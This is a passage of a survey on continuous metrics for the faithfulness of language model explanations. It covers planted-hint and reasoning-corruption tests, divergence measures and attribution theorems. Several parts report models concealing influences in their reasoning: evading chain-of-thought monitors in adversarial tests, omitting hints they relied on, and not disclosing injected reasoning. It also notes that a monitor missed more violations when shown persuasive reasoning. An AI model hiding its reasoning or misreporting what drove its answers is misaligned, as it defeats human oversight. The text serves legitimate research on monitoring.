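# Continuous, theoretically grounded metrics for the faithfulness of language model explanations

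## Faithfulness, explanations and the quantities used to score them

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most models will explain their answers on request. For example, a model asked to check a claim will return a verdict and, before or after it, a few sentences of reasons. The same process generates the verdict and the reasons, and nothing in it forces the reasons to describe how the model reached the verdict. A faithfulness metric takes the input, the answer, the explanation and the model, and returns a number for how accurately the explanation represents what actually produced the answer.

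Interest in such scores used to come mostly from medicine, law and other fields where a wrong decision can do serious harm. AI developers now have their own reason to want them, because they read models' written reasoning as a safety check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on September 3 with the model GPT-6 Astra, lists this monitoring among the company's protections. It also reports that Astra's monitorability (roughly, how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning) was lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The evidence comes largely from adversarial evaluations, in which testers instruct the model to evade the monitor. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did.

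More text does not always help the overseer, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a monitoring model missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the action log, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a cause. An obvious possibility is that the reasoning gave a convincing account of the bad actions.

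### What faithfulness is, and what it is easily confused with

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and most of the field cites this definition. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with no explanation than with a plausible one that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

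An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using any human ratings to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them.

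They also exclude human-supplied correct answers, since an explanation of a mistake can be as faithful as an explanation of a success. If a model multiplies two numbers wrongly, writes down the wrong product and bases its answer on it, the explanation is faithful even though the answer is wrong. A model that recalls a correct answer from its training data and adds a valid textbook derivation gives an unfaithful explanation, because it did not use the derivation to reach the answer.

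Monitorability overlaps with faithfulness but is not the same. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The textbook derivation would score well on both.

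The trouble with the 2020 definition is the phrase "reasoning process". A neural network carries out billions of multiplications, and it isn't obvious what would count as the reasoning in them, or how to compare it with a paragraph of English. Jacovi and Goldberg found no formal definition in the literature. What they found was a collection of tests resting on three mostly unstated assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
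- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of each other.

The last of these fails on a phrase as simple as "not good". The others also have easy counterexamples, and researchers kept finding them and showing one explanation method after another to be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some input, and no method can meet a strict pass/fail standard. They asked instead for a graded notion of faithfulness that could be used to judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps for one model and task or one region of inputs, but they did not propose a formula.

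### Kinds of explanation

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, sets out the main forms with a single fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots. A feature attribution assigns a number to each of the $n$ tokens of the input,

$$\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n), \qquad a_i \in \mathbb{R},$$

where $a_i$ estimates how much token $i$ contributed to the answer. In the example the high scores might go to "Rodney", "California" and "USA". One way to get the numbers is to delete or mask each token and see how the output moves; others use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, or fit a simple model that imitates the big one near this input. A rationale is cruder: a subset of the input words, marked as the reason for the answer. Keeping the highest-scoring tokens turns an attribution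 into a rationale. Neither form shows that "USA" and "California" matter as a pair, and Sun's thesis also covers attributions that score pairs of words or phrases for this reason.

Free-text explanations can bring in things the input never mentions, such as background knowledge. Here the order of writing matters. In a post-hoc explanation the model first answers and then explains:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y}).$$

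The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from", $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ the answer and $z$ the explanation. In a chain of thought the reasoning $r$ comes first:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r).$$

"Self-explanation" covers both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. A post-hoc explanation $z$ cannot have influenced the answer, because the answer already existed. In a chain of thought, the answer is conditioned on both the question $x$ and the reasoning $r$, so $r$ can influence the answer, but the model may also answer from $x$ alone and ignore $r$. As Sun points out, chain of thought came into use mainly because it improves performance, and its use as an explanation is a by-product.

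### The general form of a metric

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write a faithfulness metric as a function

$$\mathcal{F}(x, y, \varepsilon, M) \in \mathbb{R},$$

with input $x$, answer $y$, explanation $\varepsilon$ and model $M$. A higher value means a more faithful explanation. The last argument is the one that readers of explanations tend to forget. Take the question whether Paris is the capital of France, and two models altered so that one holds Berlin to be the capital and the other London. Both answer "No". The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to one of them and unfaithful to the other, although the question, the answer and the explanation are identical. No amount of staring at the text will reveal which.

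A binary metric is the special case in which $\mathcal{F}$ takes only the values 0 and 1. Its average over a thousand questions may be a decimal such as 0.37, but that is a pass rate, since each case contributes only a pass or a fail. A continuous metric measures the size of an effect within each case. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) shows what a binary test misses. If inserting a word into a question raises the probability of some answer from 49% to 51%, the top answer changes, so the test treats the word as important. If inserting another word raises the probability from 1% to 49%, the top answer stays the same, so the test treats that word as irrelevant, though it had a far larger effect.

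### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues also noticed that the literature was using "faithfulness" for two properties. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects what drove the decision, even if it was written after the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning, which is possible only when the explanation comes before the answer.

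An explanation can be accurate without the model depending on it, and the reverse is also possible. A post-hoc explanation may correctly name the one word that decided the model's answer, even though deleting the explanation would not change that answer. A model may also depend heavily on its written reasoning but use the words as a private code, so that a human reader learns nothing true from them. Siegel and colleagues give this as a reason to measure content separately from dependence. Their other reason is that more powerful models may be able to solve a growing range of tasks without writing anything down, which may make dependence hard to secure however accurate the text is.

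*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more recent experiment that separates influence from disclosure by tampering with the reasoning itself. The experiment inserts a fragment into a model's reasoning that tells the model to leave out an expected item and gives a justification. In the mild version, the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. In the extreme version, it should avoid him because he is a human and the model hates humans. The planted reasoning affected the output, but the models did not disclose it. A single score that mixed influence with disclosure would hide this discrepancy.

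### Early tests: planted hints

Later work very often refers to two early sets of tests from 2023. Both are based on sensible intuitions about how an unfaithful explanation would behave, but neither comes with a proof of what its scores estimate.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the planted hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompt towards a particular answer and found that models followed the bias while their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, lay out the usual procedure:

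1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the other options at random and add a hint pointing to it, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. Other versions put the answer in the question's metadata, or mark it with black squares in the prompt.
3. Put the hinted question to the model and record the new reasoning and the new answer.
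4. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
5. Score 1 if the reasoning acknowledges the hint and 0 if it does not. A second language model usually makes this judgement.

Hint tests are appealing because the experimenter planted the hint and so knows at least one thing that influenced the answer. Models usually score poorly. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small open models on three question sets with three kinds of hint, and found that at least 80% of the retained cases counted as unfaithful. Larger models did somewhat better in an April 2025 Anthropic study, as reported by Exame. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

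Zaman and Srivastava reproduce the result but dispute the usual reading of it. They argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, since any short text has to leave things out. They sampled each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one explanation in $k$ attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, that chance was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it and below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and black squares hints, extra attempts hardly raised it. These results weaken the case for treating an omitted hint as evidence of unfaithfulness, at least for hints like the professor one. They are only a limited defence of the explanations, though, because someone relying on an explanation normally reads just one attempt.

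### Early tests: damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's reasoning while keeping the question fixed. Each test targets one way the reasoning could be unfaithful. Most of their experiments used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 samples of reasoning per question.

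| Test | What the experimenters do | Failure they look for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer | Reasoning that comes after the conclusion is already settled | The reasoning changed the answer over 60% of the time on algebra problems (AQuA), under 10% on three science sets |
| Adding mistakes | Replace one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there | The same | Nearly the same ranking of tasks |
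| Paraphrasing | Have a model that cannot see the question reword the opening of the reasoning | Information hidden in the choice of words | Accuracy barely moved |
| Filler tokens | Replace the reasoning with a string of dots | Useful computation that the extra tokens permit but the text does not show | No gain in accuracy from the dots |
| With and without reasoning | Compare the direct answer with the answer after reasoning | Reasoning the model did not need | A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one on seven of eight tasks |

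One of their samples illustrates the mistake test. The task is to find the share of a population that owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. In its reasoning, the model correctly multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. The experimenters then change 24% to 20% in that reasoning. Continuing from the altered text, the model gets 6%, finds no such option and picks 4.67%, which shows that it was using its written reasoning.

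For each task, Lanham and colleagues plot how often the model still gives its original answer when its reasoning is shortened or damaged. They then take the area over the curve, which is larger when the answer changes more often. For early answering, this area was 0.44 on AQuA and 0.02 on an easy set of school science questions. The model's reliance on its reasoning did not track how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-largest area at 0.26, though reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point.

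The comparison with and without reasoning is the cheapest of the tests. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, write it as

$$\text{Unfaithfulness}(M, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{NoCoT}(M, x) = \text{CoT}(M, x)\right],$$

the share of questions in a dataset $D$ on which the model $M$ gives the same answer either way. (The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.) Lanham and colleagues concluded from it that larger models often reason less faithfully, a finding that Bentham and colleagues showed to be entangled with accuracy.

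Two details cause confusion in later papers. First, a changed answer counts as evidence for faithfulness when the experimenter cuts or corrupts the reasoning, but as evidence against it when the experimenter only rewords the reasoning. Second, the meaning of "filler tokens" has changed. Lanham and colleagues checked whether dots improve accuracy, whereas Zaman and Srivastava test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by replacing the reasoning with dots and checking whether the answer changes.

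All of these tests can expose particular kinds of unfaithfulness, but passing them does not guarantee faithfulness, as Lanham and colleagues said. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that existing evaluations do not distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to. This matters for safety because a model that merely tends to write out its reasoning might stop, whereas one that needs to cannot stop without getting worse at the task.

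### The statistical quantities

Replacing pass and fail with a degree requires a measure of how far an answer has moved. Let $P$ be the model's probabilities over the possible answers before some intervention and $Q$ its probabilities afterwards. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The total variation distance runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap) and equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a prediction over three options goes from $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. The absolute differences are 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The distance is half their sum, 0.6, which is the amount of probability that moved from the first option to the third.

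KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, weighted by the first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

For the same prediction this is $0.7 \ln 7 + 0.2 \ln 1 + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{1}{7} = 0.6 \ln 7$, about 1.17 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). KL divergence has no upper limit, and it generally depends on which distribution comes first, although the order makes no difference in this example because the change only swaps two probabilities. If a two-option prediction instead moves from $(0.99, 0.01)$ to $(1, 0)$, the total variation distance is 0.01, while the KL divergence is infinite in one direction and about 0.01 in the other.

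Siegel and colleagues chose total variation distance because it is symmetric and gives less weight to shifts between tiny probabilities, which are unlikely to alter the answer. In one of their examples, Llama 2 70B is told that four horses are pulling a carriage and must classify the statement that the horses are scrawny. It assigns 75.0% to "neutral" and 23.6% to "contradiction". When the horses are described as "joyous", those figures change to 4.9% and 94.4%, a distance of 0.70, and the model's new explanation mentions that the horses are joyous.

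Entropy measures how uncertain a single distribution is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{y} P(y) \ln P(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Both distributions in the three-option example have the same entropy, about 0.80 nats, so a metric based on the change in entropy would be zero even though the model switched answers. That is a defect if the explanation is about the answer. Sun uses entropy-based shifts for explanations of the model's uncertainty, where they make sense.

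Conditional mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another once a third is known. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and written reasoning $R$,

$$I(X; Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid X, R),$$

where $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the reasoning, and $H(Y \mid X, R)$ is what remains for someone who has read the question too. Imagine a model that answers yes/no questions, half of them with yes, and writes the same empty paragraph before every answer. The paragraph leaves the answer a coin toss, worth $\ln 2$ or about 0.69 nats. If the question settles the answer, the conditional mutual information is the full 0.69. If instead every piece of reasoning ends by stating the answer the model goes on to give, it is zero. Zero does not prove that the reasoning did the work, since a model could settle on an answer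 first and then announce it in the text.

The Pearson correlation compares two lists of numbers across many cases. If $I_i$ is the impact of intervention $i$ on the prediction, $M_i$ is how much importance the explanation gives to the thing changed, and bars denote averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})(M_i - \bar{M})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}}.$$

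The correlation lies between −1 and 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For example, if four inserted words shift a prediction by 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the explanations mention only the first two, then $M$ is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the correlation is 0.99. If the explanations mention all four words, $M$ doesn't vary, so the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined.

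## What a continuous faithfulness score would need in order to be theoretically grounded

Total variation distance, KL divergence and similar quantities replace a pass-or-fail result with a degree, but that alone does not make the result a measure of faithfulness. If replacing a model's reasoning with dots shifts its answer distribution by 0.4, the 0.4 measures a change in the model's behavior. Using it as a faithfulness score also requires showing that larger shifts go with more faithful explanations.

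### Why a plausible test gives no guarantee

Faithfulness has no known reference point, like the melting ice used to check a thermometer, because nobody observes the reasoning that actually produced a language model's answer. For this reason, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) treats the existing metrics as proxies and checks only how far they agree with one another as training changes a model. Such agreement is limited evidence that the proxies measure faithfulness, since they can share a flaw.

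Passing a test rules out only the kind of unfaithfulness the test was designed to detect. Suppose a planted hint steers a model towards option B, and the model writes a calculation that ends in B and relies on that calculation for its answer. Corrupting the calculation changes the answer, so the model passes Lanham and colleagues' mistake test, but it fails the hint test because the calculation never mentions the hint.

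Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran the main faithfulness tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks and got widely differing verdicts. If the tests all estimated one precisely defined quantity, at least some of them would be wrong, and researchers could look for the error. Without such a quantity, no one can show that any score is right or wrong.

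### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Each test feeds a model specially designed inputs and checks whether its outputs are consistent, but none compares the explanation with the model's internal computation. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use separate sets of parameters to produce answers and explanations that happen to agree, and a deceptive model might give consistent outputs that hide what produced them.

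"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" concludes that its own continuous measure, CC-SHAP, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, as earlier tests do. CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, which credit each input token with the average change in the output when that token joins various subsets of the others. It computes one set of credits for the answer and another for the explanation, then scores how well the two match. This brings the comparison closer to how the model handles its input, but matching credits could still come from different computations. Full access to the model would not settle the matter either, because it is unclear how far the two computations could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

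The objection is right about agreement between outputs in general, but it is much weaker against a test that intervenes on the input. If an experimenter changes one word while holding everything else fixed, and the model's probabilities change, then the word influenced the answer. A drug trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure without showing how, and an experimenter can likewise learn what an answer depends on without looking inside the model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base chain-of-thought faithfulness on this idea. They take a factor that the reasoning presented as decisive, change it in a second version of the prompt, and check whether the model's behaviour on the two prompts fits what the reasoning implied.

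How well the reply works depends on what the explanation claims. "I answered no because the horses are joyous" is a claim about dependence on the input, which edits to the input can confirm or refute. "I first multiplied and then compared" is a claim about intermediate steps, and it could be true of one model and false of another that behaves identically on every input. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still holds for claims of this second kind. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure through degenerate behaviour, such as becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

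### A target, a scale and a baseline

Several papers supply parts of what a well-founded score would need. Together with some ordinary statistics, the parts come to seven requirements:

- a defined target quantity
- a scale whose values have a meaning
- a known score for an uninformative explanation
- continuity in the model's probabilities
- interventions that keep inputs realistic
- stability under choices that should not matter
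- an estimator with a stated error

The list is a compilation and not an agreed standard, and some of its items pull against each other.

For the target quantity, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a general form that covers feature attributions and rationales:

$$F(\varepsilon; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right].$$

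Here $s$ is the model's score for its answer, such as a probability. Each comparison $\omega$, drawn from a distribution $\nu$, pairs the original input $x$ with an altered one. The rule $\ell$ grades the model's response based on what the explanation $\varepsilon$ claims, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing metrics in this form. People who disagree about a score may be measuring different things until $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are fixed, after which any remaining dispute concerns measurement error.

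In their example of a refused loan, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The lender must give the applicant a notice naming the two main reasons for the refusal. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so the lender would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Whether the notice is faithful therefore depends on whether "main reason" means the factor with the largest share of the increase in log-odds or the one whose correction would lower them most. For the same kind of reason, common metrics for rationales can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

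A score can also have a defined target and still be hard to read. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give a measure whose values do have a meaning. For a classifier $f$, an explanation function $e$ and a distribution $\mu$ of inputs met in practice, the consistency at input $x$ is

$$m(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\left[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\right],$$

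the chance that another input with the same explanation also gets the same label. Suppose a classifier explains a set of photographs with "contains a zebra" and labels 90% of them "savannah" and 10% "zoo". The average consistency is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this average equals the accuracy of a reader who sees only the explanation and guesses labels in proportion to how often they occur with it.

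*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan et al., 2026) defines the Explanation Reliability Index as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation under small disturbances. If an ordinary distance is used to measure that change, the score depends on the units of the attributions. For example, a change of 0.01 in attributions expressed as probabilities gives a score of 0.99. When the same attributions are expressed in percentage points, the change is 1 and the score is 0.5.

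Even the well-defined 0.82 needs a baseline. If the classifier labels 90% of all photographs "savannah", then the explanation "this is a photograph", attached to every one of them, also scores 0.82. The requirement is that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{F}(x, y, \tilde\varepsilon, M)\right] = b$$

for a known $b$ well below the top of the scale, where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is an explanation chosen without regard to what influenced the answer. The reliability index fails badly here, because an explanation that never changes has $\Delta = 0$ and gets a perfect 1. Sengupta and colleagues offer the index as a complement to faithfulness, so this counts against misuse of the index more than against their work. For some metrics that compare stated with measured influences, theorems limit how high an uninformative explanation can score.

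### Continuity, realism and stability

With $P$ and $Q$ again standing for the model's answer distributions before and after an intervention, one formal version of continuity is that, for some constant $L$,

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q) - \mathcal{F}(P',Q')| \le L\left[\text{TVD}(P,P') + \text{TVD}(Q,Q')\right],$$

so that a tiny change in the model's probabilities cannot cause a jump in the score. The filler-token score in *CASE* (2026), the share of questions on which the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, violates it. Take a yes/no question where a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with its reasoning and 50.1% with dots. The question contributes 0. If the second figure were 49.9%, the question would contribute 1, although the total variation distance has only gone from 0.399 to 0.401. Drawing the two answers at random from their distributions would make the expected score continuous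 but spoil the baseline, since a model at 50% in both conditions would change its answer half the time by luck. Continuity is easy to obtain, and it doesn't follow that a continuous score tracks faithfulness better than a binary one, which only tests can decide.

In its simplest form, realism means that an intervention should never produce an input that has essentially no chance of occurring in use. Formally, $\mu(x') > 0$ wherever $\nu(x') > 0$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs in use and $\nu$ is the distribution of altered inputs. Replacing an argument with a page of dots may well break this rule. The answer might then change because the input is strange, so the change would be weak evidence that the model had relied on the argument.

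Testing an explanation on realistic inputs can miss its errors, though. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, imagine a credit model that gives everyone in one ethnic group a low score, in data where most members of the group have low incomes. An explainer that imitates the model using income alone will be accurate on nearly all realistic applicants, but will wrongly suggest that the model ignores ethnicity. A rich applicant from that group would expose the error, but such applicants are rare in the data. A metric's definition should therefore specify which inputs it uses and how unusual they are. The choice of inputs also limits where the score applies. As Dasgupta and colleagues point out, an explanation of an animal recogniser may safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

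Stability means that the score should hardly move when the experimenter varies something irrelevant, such as the random seed, the masking symbol or the model that judges the explanations. For any two such set-ups $g$ and $g'$ and a small tolerance $\eta$,

$$|\mathcal{F}_g(x,y,\varepsilon,M) - \mathcal{F}_{g'}(x,y,\varepsilon,M)| \le \eta.$$

Parcalabescu and Frank describe a likely violation. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) used hand-written rules for each dataset to turn a model's explanation into a new input, then checked whether the prediction stayed the same. This test flagged up to 14% of explanations as unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40% on another. A second test on the same two datasets showed no such gap, which suggests that the rules caused the difference, not the explanations.

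Stability of the metric is different from stability of the explanation. Sengupta and colleagues want explanations to stay the same under small input noise, duplicated features and minor model updates, which is sensible when, for example, a temperature is recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. But if a model reacts erratically to small changes, a faithful explanation has to change with it, as Potyka and colleagues argue. Smoothing the explanation would hide a real fault in the model.

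### Estimation error

Most target quantities involve averages over more inputs than anyone can run. An estimate $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_n$ from $n$ cases should come with a guarantee of the form

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{\mathcal{F}}_n - \mathcal{F}| > \eta\right) \le \alpha.$$

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of an average of independent scores between 0 and 1. With the 500 questions in *CASE*, the average lies within about 0.06 of its true value with at least 95% probability, so a difference of 0.03 between two models would be little evidence that they differ. Adding questions does not reduce the error within each score. For example, exact Shapley values for a 50-token input require about $10^{15}$ subsets of tokens, and CC-SHAP estimates them from 101.

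Sometimes no practical sample is enough. *DISCRET* (2024) writes out Dasgupta and colleagues' estimator of consistency as

$$\hat{m} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[C_x > 1]\,\frac{C_{x,\hat{y}(x)} - 1}{C_x - 1},$$

where $C_x$ counts the sampled inputs that share $x$'s explanation and $C_{x,\hat{y}(x)}$ counts those that share its label too. If a model words every explanation differently, every $C_x$ is 1 and the estimate is 0, whatever the truth. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible unless explanations compress the inputs, meaning that many inputs share an explanation. Free-text reasoning almost never repeats itself word for word, so applying their measure to it would first require some way of deciding when two explanations amount to the same one.

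### Faithful attributions on continuous data

Potyka and colleagues carry out part of this programme for feature attributions. Let $C(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that a classifier gives to some label. An attribution $\mathbf{a}$ is locally qualitatively faithful if its signs are right near the input: where $a_i > 0$, a small enough increase in feature $i$ raises $C$ and a small enough decrease lowers it, and the reverse where $a_i < 0$. It is locally quantitatively faithful if its sizes are right too, in the sense that

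$$C(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{h}) = C(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{h}^\top \mathbf{a} + r(\mathbf{h}), \qquad \lim_{\mathbf{h}\to 0}\frac{r(\mathbf{h})}{\|\mathbf{h}\|} = 0.$$

The error $r$ must shrink faster than the change $\mathbf{h}$. Potyka and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable classifier, the gradient $\nabla C(\mathbf{x})$ is the only attribution that meets the quantitative definition. A qualitatively faithful attribution must also never have the opposite sign to the gradient. The uniqueness proof is short because the definition is nearly the textbook definition of a derivative.

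The sign an explanation assigns to a feature may be correct only locally. Take an anomaly detector with one feature and $C(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x^2})$. Moving $x$ from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.5, and moving it on to 1 raises the probability to 0.73, so no single sign is right across the whole range. Global qualitative faithfulness is possible when the classifier is monotonic, so that raising a feature always pushes the output the same way.

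The theorem doesn't cover language models, because text is discrete and a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Potyka and colleagues attribute the gradient's poor reputation on text and images to this discreteness. They may be right, but their result still doesn't directly apply to such data. The gradient has other drawbacks even on continuous data. It depends on units, so recording a length in centimetres instead of metres divides that feature's score by 100 and can change how the features rank. And when a logistic classifier assigns 99.99% probability to a class, each feature's gradient is only about 0.0001 times its weight, even if removing one feature would change the predicted class.

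### The attribution impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a negative result about ranking features by importance. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, according to whatever attribution method is in use. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
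- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might have produced.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

Suppose that two features, $j$ and $k$, are strongly correlated, and that one trained model relies more on $j$ while another relies more on $k$. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. A stable ranking then puts $j$ first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public tabular datasets and found that, in 68% of them, retraining with a new random seed often reversed the order of at least one correlated pair.

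The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite orders exist. To show that such models are unavoidable, Caraker and colleagues also assume that the features are interchangeable in the data and that the training method does not favour either. Those conditions suit two near-duplicate columns in a table but not words, since swapping "not" and "bad" changes what a sentence means, and a language model has no fixed set of features that recurs from one input to the next. Models with opposite orders could still exist for particular words. When Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds, 14.5% of adjacent token pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. They measured importance by attention weights, which are a questionable guide to what a model relies on, and they call the result preliminary evidence, not an extension of the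 theorem.

The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests for someone auditing one deployed model. An auditor should not require explanations to be stable across retrained models, because models that rely on different features should have different explanations. The theorem matters more to a scientist who reads one model's ranking as a finding about the world. Caraker and colleagues suggest that such a scientist average the importances over many trained models and accept ties.

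### A proof about a formula is not evidence about faithfulness

Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, and found two contradictions in their original assumptions. But no proof checker can establish that $\varphi$ captures what a model relied on. The theorem takes $\varphi$ as given and uses "faithful" to mean faithful to $\varphi$.

Two sound results about SHAP, a widely used attribution method based on Shapley values, differ sharply. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so anyone can read the label off the explanation. By the same measure, the explanation "the answer is B" would be perfect for every question answered B. Potyka and colleagues compared SHAP's scores with the weights of logistic regression models, whose workings are fully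 known, and found average rank correlations of 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27 on three datasets. The gradient scored 1.00 on all three because it is proportional to the weights. Potyka and colleagues interpret the low correlations as a failure of SHAP, but SHAP may measure something different. It scores a feature by its departure from a baseline value, so a feature with a large weight but an average value gets a score near zero.

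The same attribution value can even satisfy one formal criterion and violate another. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, complain that no one has formally stated the problem explanation methods should solve. They derive the importance that popular methods assign to a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. If $x_1$ is the signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, a good model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Most of the methods they studied give such a feature non-zero importance, which they consider misleading. Yet changing $x_2$ changes the model's output, so an attribution of zero would be unfaithful to the model.

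A formula that seems reasonable can still fail to capture faithfulness, so a score also needs empirical testing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) derives several scores for chains of thought and tests whether they rank two models in the expected order. All the scores differed significantly between the models, but one based on KL divergence reversed the expected order. That order came from labels of what the models had put into words, which are only a proxy for faithfulness, so the reversal counts against the score only as far as the labels can be trusted.

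## Deleting parts of the input: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

The most direct way to test whether a word mattered to a model's answer is to remove the word and see how the answer changes. Three widely used scores for rationales and feature attributions use this idea. All three are continuous, but they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders of faithfulness.

### The three scores

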